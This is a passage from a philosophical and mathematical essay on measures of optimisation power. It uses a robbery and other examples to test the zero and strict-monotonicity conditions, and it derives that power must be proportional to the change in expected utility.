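If the default is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, including what other people would then have done, the caretaker and Ann are no longer counterexamples. The zero condition assigns Ann zero power only if Ben would have stayed at home had she done nothing, in which case her campaign gained her nothing.

The case is harder if the owner would immediately notice the caretaker doing nothing and hire someone equally good. The building would be sound in spring either way, so the caretaker has zero power even though he does all the work. We can get a positive score by treating the two caretakers as one agent and asking what would happen if neither did anything, but that changes whose power we are measuring. Zero is the right score for the first caretaker alone if power means the difference he makes rather than the work he does.

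Changing the default can also change the robbery's score. The robbery leaves the man's expected utility at 10, the same as doing nothing. That is a gain of 10 compared with his present lack of income, which has a utility of 0, and a loss of 3.3 compared with choosing at random between the robbery, the job and doing nothing, which averages 13.3. But the objection doesn't depend on these numbers, because whichever default we choose, some successful robbery will leave expected utility unchanged. If the default is random choice, the robbery scores zero when the takings have a utility of about 15. If the default is his present income, it scores zero when he already has an income worth 10 and gives it up to become a robber.

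## Does a successful robbery show that the condition is wrong?

The commenter who raised the robbery objection on *Optimisation Measures* said only that the job brings in more money than the robbery, and asked why the robbery should therefore need less optimisation power. They didn't have in mind a robbery that gains nothing. They took the example as a reason to doubt both the zero condition and strict monotonicity, but which of the two it counts against depends on how much the robbery pays.

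In the running example, an unemployed man assigns a utility of 0 to having no income, 10 to the takings of a robbery and 20 to a wage. The table shows what happens if we change the utility of the takings but keep the default probabilities the same.

| Utility of the takings | Default expected utility | Change from the robbery | Change from the job | Condition that fixes the robbery's score or sign |
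|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.05 | +4.95 | +9.95 | Strict monotonicity |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | +10 | Zero condition |
| 5 | 9.95 | −4.95 | +10.05 | Strict monotonicity |

If the takings are worth 15, the zero condition doesn't apply to the robbery. Strict monotonicity ranks the robbery below the job, so anyone who thinks the robbery took at least as much power as the job must reject strict monotonicity. They can still keep the zero condition, for instance by counting difficulty only when an action raises expected utility.

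The zero condition applies only if the takings are worth exactly 10. To reject it, we need only think that the robbery took some power, which is easier to believe than the commenter's stronger claim that it took more power than the job. Because of the derivation from continuity, rejecting the zero condition in this way usually means giving up strict monotonicity too. If the takings are worth 5 and doing nothing scores zero, strict monotonicity makes the robber's power negative, so he has less power than if he had done nothing.

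### The two replies

One of the two researchers replied that he understood the commenter to be suggesting that power should depend on how difficult a result is to achieve, not how desirable it is. He called this very reasonable but gave two considerations against it.

The first was that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. If someone neither enjoys robbing banks nor makes much money from it, he might not be very impressed that they can do it, even if it is objectively difficult.

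Yudkowsky's measure already works a little like this, since it assigns zero optimisation power to any sequence of coin flips if the agent doesn't care how the coins land. If we disregard improbable results that an agent doesn't care about, it seems natural to also disregard an improbable result that the agent values no more than doing nothing. A man who gives the takings a utility of 10 is in this position, because he is indifferent between robbing and leaving things to chance.

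This is a decent argument for the zero condition but a weaker one for strict monotonicity. We could credit only useful actions and still score those by their difficulty. A robbery with takings worth 10 would then score zero, while one with takings worth 10.01 would get full credit for its difficulty and might score higher than the job. That rule meets the zero condition but violates strict monotonicity, and the jump in score violates continuity. To get strict monotonicity, we would have to assume that only usefulness matters, which the commenter doubted.

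The researcher also suggested that the desirability of what someone achieves is a rough guide to their range of options. People try to get what they want, so someone who gets something very desirable probably had a lot to choose from. Difficulty is a weaker guide, because we don't expect people to aim for difficult results. He called this an afterthought and added that there may be better ways to measure someone's range of options.

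Measuring the man's range of options doesn't help with the robbery. He can either rob someone or take the job, so his range of options is the same whichever he does. The measure should therefore give both actions the same score, but strict monotonicity requires different scores.

The idea is more plausible when we compare different people who have each chosen their best option. But an heir may inherit a fortune without having had any choice, and a prisoner may have many ways to spend the afternoon, all of them bad. The idea also doesn't support the zero condition, because someone already certain of the best possible outcome can't raise their expected utility, however many options they have. If we want to know about people's options, it would be better to measure them directly.

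### Improbable outcomes and difficult ones

Neither reply rules out the suggestion that power is about difficulty. To test it, we need to decide what "difficult" means.

The simplest way to put a number on it is surprisal, which is minus the base-two logarithm of the default probability of one particular outcome, whatever its value. The takings had a default probability of 0.01, so the robbery scores 6.64 bits. The wage had a default probability of 0.495, so the job scores 1.01 bits. Yudkowsky's measure uses the probability of doing at least as well, which gives quite different results:

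| Action | Surprisal | Yudkowsky's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 6.64 | 0.99 |
| Job | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Doing nothing | 1.07 | 0.51 |

Measured by surprisal, the robbery took more power than the job, as the commenter says. But doing nothing also scores higher than the job. Its average over the three outcomes is 0.495 × 1.01 + 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.495 × 1.01 ≈ 1.07 bits, and the job scores 1.01. We can correct this by measuring how far the action moves the whole distribution away from the default. One form of KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, gives zero to doing nothing and still gives 6.64 bits to the robbery and 1.01 to the job.

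The correction leaves two other problems. A man who makes sure he has no income scores 1.01 bits, the same as for the job, because the calculation doesn't use his preferences. The score also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we divide the wage into fifty equally likely jobs, each has a default probability of 0.0099, and taking any one of them scores 6.66 bits, slightly more than the robbery. Yudkowsky's measure still gives 1.01 bits if the man likes all fifty jobs equally.

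On Yudkowsky's measure, a successful robbery can never score higher than a job that is certain and pays more, whatever the probabilities. Every outcome at least as good as the wage is also at least as good as the takings, so the chance of doing at least as well as the wage can't be higher than the chance of doing at least as well as the takings. The measure does conflict with the zero condition, but hardly any of the robbery's 0.99 bits comes from its rarity. Nearly all of the score comes from the man avoiding having no income, which he had about an even chance of doing anyway. If we cut the default chance of the takings to one in a million and split the rest evenly between the other two outcomes, the robbery's score rises by only about 0.01 bits.

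So of these two measures, only surprisal reflects how rare the robbery is, and rare things aren't always difficult. Suppose the default probability is a forecast of what the man would do anyway. Then

default probability of the takings = (chance that he attempts the robbery) × (chance that he succeeds if he attempts it).

The chance of a successful robbery is 0.01 if he has a 0.0125 chance of trying and a 0.8 chance of succeeding once he tries. It is also 0.01 if those chances are 0.5 and 0.02. In the first case, the robbery is easy, but he probably won't try it because he has a conscience or is afraid of prison. In the second case, he may well try it, but it is very hard. Surprisal is 6.64 bits in both cases. If we count only the chance of success once he tries, the scores are 0.32 and 5.64 bits.

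Using inaction as the default removes the man's willingness from the calculation, but an outcome can still be improbable without being difficult to achieve. Shoelaces are extremely unlikely to end up tied unless someone ties them, which most people can do without thinking.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave another example of this. One of two adjacent buttons produces the best possible world by the agent's standards, and the other produces a taco. Suppose the best world has a one in a billion chance by default, and something at least as good as a taco has an even chance. Yudkowsky's measure then gives about 30 bits for pressing the first button and 1 bit for pressing the second, even though the two presses seem equally hard to the agent.

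The commenter wanted a measure to reflect how hard a goal is for a particular agent in a particular environment. For example, picking up a water bottle is trivial if one is beside you, but vastly harder if you have to build the bottle out of matter in thermodynamic equilibrium. The commenter also hesitated to attribute much power to someone who is happiest watching television at home all the time.

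The buttons do show that Yudkowsky's measure isn't a measure of difficulty. Expected utility isn't one either, since it also favours the first button. But this isn't obviously a fault. If we gave both presses the same score, we would be measuring the movement of a finger rather than its effect on the world. Perhaps most of the credit for the best possible world should go to whoever built the button, but that is a question about whose power we are measuring.

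A reader raised a similar question in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, pointing out that wealth and power also let people achieve otherwise improbable goals and asking what distinguished them from intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with a raw number of bits in some arbitrary domain. A rich person can therefore have a lot of optimisation power without being intelligent.

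### Effort

The two presses seem equally hard because they take the same effort, but Yudkowsky treated effort as separate from optimisation power. A reader had suggested to him that, for an optimiser trying to get as high as possible in a landscape, climbing the only hill seems to take less power than finding the highest of many peaks, even if a random choice of location would do equally well in both. Yudkowsky answered that the reader was trying to measure effort, which depends on who is searching. One kind of search may get stuck where another succeeds immediately.

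He also mentioned a program that plays provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. If a problem took no optimisation power once someone had a mechanical way to solve it, playing checkers would now take none, which he evidently thought strange.

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* drew the opposite lesson from two mathematical problems. In the first, we know the sum of two numbers and one of the numbers, and find the other by subtraction. In the second, we have a logical formula and must make each variable true or false so that the whole formula is true. No known method is fast for every such formula.

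Suppose the missing number has 200 binary digits, and the formula has 200 variables and exactly one solution. A random guess has a 1 in 2²⁰⁰ chance of being right in either case, so solving either problem scores 200 bits. The commenter thought a definition isn't very useful if it makes a simple calculator program as powerful as a device that could solve all problems of the second kind.

Other readers of the same post argued about whether Yudkowsky's measure already takes resources into account. One complained that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, gets the maximum score. The reply was that it does so only if it has time to finish. An AI that is due to be smashed in a year and spends the whole year searching achieves nothing and scores zero. This seems right if we are scoring a particular system with its own hardware and deadline. But it doesn't give a score for the search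 method itself, since ten minutes and ten years of searching would get different results.

If power means effort, we can't tell from the example whether the robbery or the job takes more power. The robbery might take one evening and the job three months of applications, or the robbery might take months of planning and the job a single phone call. The default distribution, the achieved distributions and the utilities are the same either way, so a measure that uses only these can't measure the man's effort. Every measure of this form would then be wrong, including Yudkowsky's, and dropping the zero condition wouldn't solve the problem.

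Defining power as effort would also cause problems. Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence as power divided by the resources used. If power were just the resources used, this ratio would always be 1. A clumsy robber who needed a year to prepare would also have more power than a skilful one who could prepare the same robbery in a day.

Impressiveness is also distinct from optimisation power. Yudkowsky thought that measuring it requires saying a good deal about how humans think, as well as about the result. In his example, the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did their optimisation once, when they built it, but the machine has to optimise every game separately. If its play in one game is worth 3 bits, a hundred independent games are worth 300 bits, because the improbabilities multiply and their logarithms add. Few people would be a hundred times as impressed. So even if a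 pointless bank robbery isn't impressive, that may not show how much optimisation power it took.

### Difficulty and achievement

Philosophers have discussed difficulty mainly because of its connection with achievement and moral responsibility. Bradford (2016), summarising her book *Achievement* (2015) in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. Winning at chess or climbing Everest is an achievement, but winning the lottery isn't, and reaching Everest's summit by helicopter hardly is. Tying shoelaces isn't normally an achievement, though it is for someone with only one arm. The competence requirement rules out success by someone hopelessly confused about what they were doing, but it allows for luck, as in the development of penicillin.

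Bradford doesn't require an achievement's product to be valuable. Standing on top of a mountain has no value in itself, but the first ascent of Everest was a great achievement. By the same reasoning, a difficult and competent robbery could be an achievement even if the robber gained nothing. The philosopher James Griffin held instead that something manifestly bad can't be an achievement. His view resembles the reply about useful optimisation, except that he was concerned with value in general, whereas the robber's utility function covers only his own income and not the harm to his victim.

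For Bradford, an activity is difficult if it requires intense effort from the person doing it. Difficulty would then be as hard to calculate from two distributions as effort is. Von Kriegstein (2019) raises other problems with this view in *On Being Difficult*. An amateur footballer may try as hard as Lionel Messi, but Messi still does more difficult things on the pitch. The violinist Jascha Heifetz could play Paganini's caprices without effort, and it seems wrong to deny that this was an achievement. Olympic dives have an official difficulty ranking, which depends on the skill they require and doesn't simply follow physical effort.

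The philosopher Alex Guerrero distinguishes between difficulty due to the skill an activity requires and difficulty due to effort. Dana Nelkin suggests that something can also be difficult because it requires a great sacrifice of one's interests. A robbery could be difficult in this sense for a man who risks a long prison sentence, even if a child could carry it out.

Von Kriegstein proposes that one kind of difficulty is a low probability of success, judged for a broad class of people and not just for the person in question. To apply this to the robbery, we can ask what fraction of adults would succeed if they tried. Suppose a quarter would get away with the robbery, and half would get the job if they applied. Taking logarithms as before, the robbery scores 2 bits and the job 1 bit. Doing nothing scores zero, since anyone can do it.

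This is the best version of the commenter's suggestion. The score doesn't depend on how many people want to commit robbery, and the robbery can be harder than the job even though it pays less. The score conflicts with strict monotonicity, and with the zero condition when the takings are worth 10.

But it doesn't measure how far a person has steered the world. Bradford discusses someone who washes all their clothes in a basin with a washboard, which is very difficult and so counts as an achievement on her account. Suppose a washing machine would otherwise have done the job equally well. Then the person's work has not made clean clothes any more likely. A high score for optimisation power here would reflect the work rather than any effect on the clothes.

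The robbery differs slightly from this because it changes the probabilities. The takings had only a one in a hundred chance, and the robbery makes them certain. So someone could accept that difficulty isn't power and still feel that the robber has steered the world.

### Good plans that are hard to find

A plan can also be difficult in the sense that few plans are as good. *Measuring Optimization Power* scores a plan by the share of possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high, so we can use its method to test for this kind of difficulty.

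Suppose the man has 1,024 possible plans, which we weight equally. Only one of them is a successful robbery.

| Type of plan | Number of plans | Expected utility | Share of plans at least as good | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the job | 64 | 20 | 1/16 | 4 |
| Successful robbery | 1 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Leaves the default as it is | 447 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Does worse | 512 | Below 10 | More than 1/2 | Less than 1 |

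The chance of picking the robbery at random is 1 in 1,024, but this doesn't matter, because 447 plans are just as good and don't require him to do anything. The robbery gets the same score as doing nothing. If we subtract that score from every plan's score, the robbery gets zero, as the zero condition requires. This is true however we count the plans, because if two plans have equal expected utility, the same share of plans is at least as good as each of them.

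A small change in utility can break this agreement, though. If we raise the utility of the takings from 10 to 10.1, the robbery becomes slightly better than doing nothing. Only 65 plans are then at least as good as the robbery, so its score rises from 1 bit to 3.98 bits, almost as high as the job's. This measure therefore isn't continuous in the utilities, and a very small gain can take a rare plan from no credit to a lot of credit.

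Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has proposed a more elaborate measure of this kind, called goal-directed intelligence. It applies to a policy, which is a rule for what to do after any sequence of observations. We look for the simplest policy that would do at least as well as the agent's, given some goal and some beliefs about the environment. From the complexity of that policy, we subtract the complexity of the goal and of the beliefs. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if we can choose the goal and the beliefs so that

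complexity of any policy that does at least as well ≥ complexity of the beliefs + complexity of the goal + g.

In the simplest version, the complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Kosoy measures the complexity of the beliefs by their KL divergence from a universal prior that favours simple hypotheses.

Without the subtraction, we could make any behaviour look intelligent by saying that the agent wants to do exactly what it does. Such a goal takes about as long to describe as the behaviour itself, so the subtraction leaves almost nothing.

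If we hold the goal and the beliefs fixed, the result is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies, with each extra bit of complexity halving a policy's weight. For example, suppose the shortest programs for doing nothing, getting the job and robbing someone have lengths of 10, 300 and 500 bits, and the man's goal and beliefs take 100 bits in total. Assume no shorter program does as well as the job. The job gets 300 − 100 = 200 bits. The robbery gets no positive score, because doing nothing is equally good and takes only 10 bits. If the robbery were slightly better than doing nothing, it would get the same 200 bits as the job, because its score would be based on the shortest program that does at least as well, which is the job program, rather than on its own length of 500 bits.

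Kosoy also has a version that takes computing time and memory into account. It uses the logarithm of the time, so a brute-force search through all combinations of n bits adds roughly as much complexity as writing the n-bit answer into the program. A short program can solve the logical formulas by trying every combination, but with 200 variables the time alone would add about 200 bits. Unless a much quicker method exists, this version therefore assigns far more complexity to solving the formulas than to subtraction. A measure of this kind can account for computational difficulty and still give a robbery that gains nothing no more credit than doing nothing.

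Kosoy's definition also lets us assume that the man's goal is to get away with a robbery. If this goal and his beliefs again take 100 bits, and the shortest program that succeeds is 500 bits long, his optimisation power is 400 bits. By this definition, he is then a much better optimiser of robberies than of income.

The zero condition allows for this as well. If the takings have a utility of 1 and the other two outcomes have a utility of 0, the robbery raises expected utility from the default of 0.01 to 1, so strict monotonicity makes its power positive. Yudkowsky's measure gives 6.64 bits, which equals the robbery's surprisal, because an outcome's score is always its surprisal for someone who prefers that outcome to every other. We shouldn't choose such preferences after the fact merely because something improbable happened, but a man who plans a robbery does have the goal of succeeding,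 at least temporarily.

This explains why the robbery seems to take power. It steers the world a long way towards a successful robbery, but if the takings are worth 10, it doesn't steer it towards a higher income on balance, because it removes the chance of a wage as well as the chance of having nothing. The commenter's robber wanted to maximise expected income, and zero is a reasonable score for that goal when his expected income, measured in utility, is no higher than if he had done nothing.

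## How should harmful actions be scored?

An action can be harmful because it makes things worse by the utility function we use to measure power, or because it is bad for other people. The robbery objection concerned only the first kind of harm. The man's utility function covers only his income, and the robbery pays less than the job. The victim's suffering plays no part in the objection, although it may affect how readers feel about giving a robbery a high score.

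### Whose utility function?

To bring the victim in, we can give her a utility function of her own, with a utility of 0 if the man leaves her alone and −10 if he robs her. We also need a score that works for both of them. A simple one divides the change in expected utility by the range of u, which is the gap between the highest and lowest utilities:

power of action a = (E_a(u) − E_p(u)) / (highest utility − lowest utility).

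Changing the unit of u multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number, and adding a constant to u changes neither, so the score stays the same. The man's utilities run from 0 to 20. The robbery leaves his expected utility at 10, so it scores 0/20 = 0. The job raises his expected utility from 10 to 20 and scores 10/20 = 0.5.

By default, the man has a 0.01 chance of robbing the victim, so her expected utility is −0.1. The robbery lowers it to −10 and scores −9.9/10 = −0.99. If he takes the job instead, the risk of robbery disappears, and his action scores 0.01 by her utility function.

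A score always belongs to one utility function. Asking how much power the robbery took, without saying whose preferences we mean, is like asking how far away Bristol is without saying from where. If we raise the utility of the takings to 40, the robbery scores well for the man and is just as bad for his victim:

| Action | Score by the man's utility function | Score by the victim's |
|---|---|---|
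| Job, when the takings are worth 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Robbery, when the takings are worth 10 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Robbery, when the takings are worth 40 | 0.74 | −0.99 |

We can call the lucrative robbery powerful without approving of it. A measure that gave successful criminals low scores just because they were criminals wouldn't help us find out which of them to worry about.

If we still want one number that takes both people into account, we need the utility function of someone who cares about both, such as a magistrate. Suppose the takings are worth 10 again and the magistrate adds the two utility functions together. The three outcomes have utilities of 0, 0 and 20, and the robbery scores about −0.5. Multiplying the victim's utilities by 10 leaves her preferences unchanged, but it changes the magistrate's utilities to 0, −90 and 20, and the robbery's score to −0.9. The magistrate therefore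 has to decide how much the victim's loss matters compared with the man's income, because neither person's preferences determine that.

### Comparing scores across utility functions

We can't tell from the scores how much more the robbery hurts the victim than the job would help the man, because the ratio between them depends on what we divide by. Dividing by the range gives −0.99 for the victim and 0.5 for the man, so the harm looks about twice as large as the benefit. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the default distribution, which also makes the score unaffected by rescaling. The man's standard deviation is 9.95, and the victim's is only 0.995 because a robbery was so unlikely. The scores become about −10 for the victim and 1 for the man, so the harm looks ten times as large as the benefit.

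The choice of divisor doesn't affect such ratios for one person, because all of that person's scores are divided by the same number, but it matters a great deal when we compare people. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* lists five natural ways to put utility functions on a common scale, the simplest of which uses the range. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets the range as the amount of utility you would give up to take control away from a nemesis who wants the worst for you. The victim loses 99 per cent of that amount in the robbery.

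This makes the score easier to understand but no easier to compare. Suppose one victim loses her rent money and another loses pocket money that she hardly misses. If being robbed is the worst possible outcome for each of them, and equally unlikely by default, both robberies score −0.99. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that setting everyone's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0 is the only way to compare preferences, and that it is unfair. Weintraub replies in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Hausman fails to show it is the only way. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equalising the variance of each person's utilities instead, as the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. Even if that is a good rule for a vote, it may not make scores of optimisation power comparable.

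Even with an agreed scale, some goals are easier to achieve than others. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two agents that are identical except that one has an easy goal and the other has an impossible one. Should they get the same score because they are equally capable, or should the one with the easy goal score higher because it succeeds? The commenter thought we should compare only agents with the same utility function.

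The reply was that the agent with the easy goal probably does have more optimisation power. Comparisons between goals can therefore be unfair, but this is no reason to let the score depend on the units of a single utility function. This reply seems right if the score records what happened, but such a score is a poor guide to what an agent could do elsewhere. *Unsuccessful agents* holds that a program built to maximise utility is still an agent in an environment where it can't succeed. A measure based on results would give that program the same score as a stone, which is zero.

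*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also calls for a measure that separates being optimised towards a goal from being able to reach it. Its example is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every route is equally good, so we can't tell from the mouse's movements whether it would go after cheese if there were any.

### Negative, zero or positive power

Now suppose the takings are worth only 5. The robbery lowers the man's own expected utility from 9.95 to 5 and scores about −0.25. We could leave this score negative, replace it with zero, or drop the minus sign and give him 0.25 for a large effect in the wrong direction. The zero condition allows all three, because an action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero in each case. Only strict monotonicity requires the negative score.

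Altair originally wanted negative power to be possible. A commenter on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* agreed and gave the example of an entity that launches a bomb at whatever it tries to pay attention to. Such an entity works against its own values whenever it acts.

Sequences of actions provide a stronger argument for negative scores. Suppose a vandal breaks a window and then mends it. If mending has positive power and breaking has none, he gains power by doing both, and he can gain as much as he likes by repeating them. Scoring harm as positive makes this worse, since he then gains power at both steps. Under the additive rule that *Optimisation Measures* suggests for sequences, the powers of the two steps must add up to the power of leaving the window alone. If that is zero, breaking the window must be exactly as negative as mending it is positive.

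Later in the same post, Altair had doubts about negative power. He considered a process that makes expected utility fall exponentially, and decided that it was really an optimiser for the opposite utility function. If the calculation gives a negative number, he wrote, we should negate the utility function and call the power positive. A commenter made the related point that doing reliably worse than random requires trying to do badly, and some skill at it.

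This is convincing for a process that has the opposite goal, but people also lose utility through mistakes, bad luck and other people's opposition. Ann, from the earlier example, wants a bridge that has a 0.5 chance of being built if nobody campaigns. If her campaign provokes such a fierce response from Ben that the chance falls to 0.3, her action scores −0.2, but it would be absurd to conclude that she secretly opposed the bridge.

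Giving losses a score of zero fits the idea that power is the ability to get what you want. Someone who fails badly hasn't shown any more of that ability than someone who fails slightly. Garrabrant's least-change measure originally worked this way, until MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added a second part for losses. The drawback is that all losses get the same score. A man who accidentally burns his house down scores the same as one who stays in bed, even though both would much prefer the house to be standing.

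The case for giving harmful actions positive power is that reliably hitting a bad target can be as hard as hitting a good one. Someone guessing on a ten-question true-false test gets all ten wrong once in 1,024 attempts on average, as often as all ten right. A person who gets every answer wrong on purpose must know the answers. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, use such a test to discuss whether intelligence can be negative. They also quote Socrates's remark that an ignorant liar would sometimes tell the truth by accident, while a wise one could lie consistently.

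Their paper concerns Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's expected total reward over all computable environments that meet certain conditions, giving more weight to simpler ones. Alexander and Hutter allow negative rewards and define each agent's mirror image, which acts as the agent would if it mistook punishments for rewards. Each environment also has a mirror image, with the rewards reversed. If every environment has the same weight as its mirror image, an agent and its mirror image have exactly opposite scores.

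An agent that ignores rewards acts the same way when they are reversed, so it scores zero. For example, an agent that always presses the same button may be lucky in one environment, but it loses just as much in the reversed one. This resembles the zero condition in that an agent gets no credit for lucky results from a fixed habit, although here the luck averages out over many environments rather than within one gamble.

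*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) pointed out that scoring very low on the Legg–Hutter measure is as hard as scoring very high, since inverting the rewards turns one kind of agent into the other. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider dropping the minus sign from negative scores. They don't choose between the signed score, which measures performance, and the unsigned one, which measures how consistently an agent pushes rewards to either extreme. If we knew that an agent's score was negative, we could reverse its rewards and benefit from its skill, but they construct a case in which no program can always work out the sign.

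MacDermott himself later used an unsigned measure, though for a different concept. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. The paper models the mouse as seeking or avoiding cheese with varying reliability, and finds the model that best predicts what the mouse does. The score, which uses natural logarithms, is how much better this model predicts the mouse's behaviour than a coin toss would.

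| Behaviour | Unsigned score | Change in expected utility divided by range |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | −0.5 |

The last column takes random movement as the default. The mouse that always goes left is predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time, so no model of a cheese-seeker or cheese-avoider predicts it better than a coin toss. The unsigned measure therefore gives zero for unchanged expected utility in this example, as the zero condition requires.

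MacDermott and colleagues say they score seeking and avoiding cheese equally because they want to know how likely the mouse's performance is to be an accident. They add that anyone who prefers negative scores for doing worse than random can attach a minus sign. Their unsigned score doesn't conflict with negative optimisation power, because whether an agent has a goal is a different question from whether it has got closer to that goal.

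### A saboteur and a clumsy helper

The caretaker's building has a 0.4 chance of surviving the winter if everyone leaves it alone. Suppose a saboteur tampers with the boiler and cuts the chance to 0.1. In an identical building, a clumsy helper tries to improve the boiler and also cuts the chance to 0.1. The caretaker's expected utility falls from 4 to 1 in both cases.

*Optimisation Measures* distinguishes de-optimisation, which is something like accidental or collateral damage, from disoptimisation, which is deliberately making things worse by a given utility function. The helper de-optimises and the saboteur disoptimises. The post suggests a separate formula for each, but to pick one we must already know what the person intended. Any single formula that uses only the default distribution, the achieved distribution and the caretaker's utilities must give both men the same score, because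 all three are the same for both.

We can distinguish between the two men by using their own utility functions. The saboteur assigns a utility of 10 to a ruined building and 0 to a sound one, and the helper shares the caretaker's preferences.

| Treatment of losses | Either man, by the caretaker's utility function | Saboteur, by his own | Helper, by his own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative power | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
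| Zero power | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Positive power | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Negative power seems the best of these for measuring how far someone has steered the world towards a goal. It shows that both men harmed the caretaker's interests and that only the saboteur got what he wanted. It also discards the least information, because we can turn −0.3 into 0 or 0.3 afterwards but can't recover the loss from either of those numbers.

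Dropping the minus sign makes more sense for a long record than for a single action. Suppose the helper works on many buildings, lowering the chance of survival by 0.3 in half of them and raising it by 0.2 in the rest. His average score is −0.05, while a saboteur who lowers it by 0.3 in every building averages −0.3. If we drop the minus signs after averaging, the scores are 0.05 and 0.3, which reflects the saboteur's greater consistency. If we drop them before averaging, the helper scores 0.25, nearly as much as the saboteur, even though the helper's effects mostly cancel out.

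We won't detect every mistake even from a long record, because a helper whose manual has all the instructions reversed would damage every building as reliably as the saboteur. We could tell them apart by their behaviour if we gave both men a correct manual and saw which of them started looking after the boilers.

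## What is left if the zero condition and averaging are both kept?

The score that we used for the saboteur and the clumsy helper was the change in expected utility divided by the range of the utilities. It meets both the zero condition and the averaging condition, and nothing very different can meet them along with the other formal desiderata. This is Proposition 1 of *Optimisation Measures*. In the notation used here, a measure meets the first six desiderata exactly when it has the form

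power of action a = k × (E_a(u) − E_p(u)),

where k is a positive number that sets the scale. The scale can depend on the default distribution and the utility function, as long as it varies continuously with them and halves when someone doubles all the utilities. It can't depend on the action.

### How the proof works

Under the averaging condition, each outcome has its own score, and an action's power is the average score of its possible outcomes. So we only need to find the scores. The two invariance conditions imply that these scores depend on the person's preferences and not on the numbers we use to represent those preferences.

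By strict monotonicity, a gamble with a higher expected utility has a higher average score. Maximising expected score therefore leads to the same choices as maximising expected utility, so the scores are themselves a utility function for the same preferences. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two such functions can differ only in their zero and their unit, so the score of outcome x is k × u(x) + c, for some positive k and some constant c. The zero condition requires the default's average score to be zero, so c must be −k × E_p(u). Continuity then requires k to vary continuously. Conversely, any measure of this form meets the six conditions.

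In the unemployed man's case, the scores must be −10k for no income, 0 for the robbery's takings and 10k for the wage. If the takings are worth 15 instead of 10, the robbery raises expected utility by 4.95 and the job raises it by 9.95, so the robbery has just under half the job's power, whatever k is. How rare or difficult the robbery is makes no further difference.

The post says in its introduction that the desiderata can't all be satisfied at once, but after the proof it claims only "moderately strong evidence" for this. One reason for caution is that the seventh desideratum, that the measure be interesting and not weird, is too informal to use in a proof. Another is that k might depend on the default distribution and the utilities in a subtle way that makes the measure interesting. But for one person in one situation, k is a single number, so a clever choice of k could add information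 only to comparisons between different people or situations.

### A shorter derivation

The zero and averaging conditions give almost the same result on their own. The robbery leaves the man's expected utility at 10, so the takings must score zero. A fair coin toss between the wage and no income also leaves it at 10, so their scores must average zero. If the wage scores 1, having no income must score −1, which fixes all three scores.

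The general argument uses the same kind of coin toss. Let m be the default expected utility, and suppose it lies strictly between the worst and best utilities. Take any outcome x that is better than m and any outcome y that is worse. A gamble between them has expected utility m if the chance of x is (m − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)). By the zero condition, the average score of this gamble is zero, so

(m − u(y)) × (score of x) + (u(x) − m) × (score of y) = 0.

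Rearranging gives

(score of x) / (u(x) − m) = (score of y) / (u(y) − m).

Every outcome above m therefore has the same ratio, k, as every outcome below it. An outcome with a utility of exactly m scores zero. Every outcome's score is then k × (u(x) − m), and an action's power is the average of these scores, which is k × (E_a(u) − E_p(u)).

Strict monotonicity adds only that k is positive. The zero condition is much more restrictive than a rule that doing nothing scores zero. If there are 100 outcomes, the averaging condition leaves 100 scores to choose. Requiring doing nothing to score zero adds one equation and leaves 99 free choices, while the zero condition leaves only one, the value of k.

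The derivation fails if the default is the worst or the best possible. Suppose the man is certain to have no income unless he acts. No other distribution has the same expected utility, so the two conditions allow the takings to score 6 and the wage 5. Strict monotonicity rules this out, and so does continuity, because even a tiny default chance of the wage would require the takings to score about half as much as the wage.

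### Indifferent agents and reversed signs

Taken literally, the first six desiderata contradict each other. Continuity and scale invariance together would give every agent the same score as an agent who is indifferent to everything. The zero condition sets that score to zero, so every agent would score zero.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a post about combining utility functions when an agent is unsure which one is its own, describes the same problem using topology, which makes "close to" precise. If we treat utility functions that represent the same preferences as identical, the only open set that contains the constant function is the whole space, so every agent counts as arbitrarily close to an indifferent one. The post avoids this by assuming that the agent gives no weight to constant utility functions. Proposition 1 needs a similar exclusion, and its proof works once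 that is added.

There is also a mistake in the example that follows the proposition. It picks two outcomes, x₁ and x₂, and uses the formula

power of action a = (E_a(u) − E_p(u)) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂)).

If x₁ is having no income and x₂ is the wage, the job scores 10/(0 − 20) = −0.5, so an improvement counts as a loss. Swapping the two outcomes corrects the sign for this man, but reverses it for anyone who would rather have no income than work. When x₁ and x₂ are equally good, a footnote makes the score infinite whenever expected utility changes. Every improvement then has the same infinite power, which violates strict monotonicity. Dividing by the range avoids both problems, since the highest utility minus the lowest is positive for everyone who isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

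### Choosing the scale

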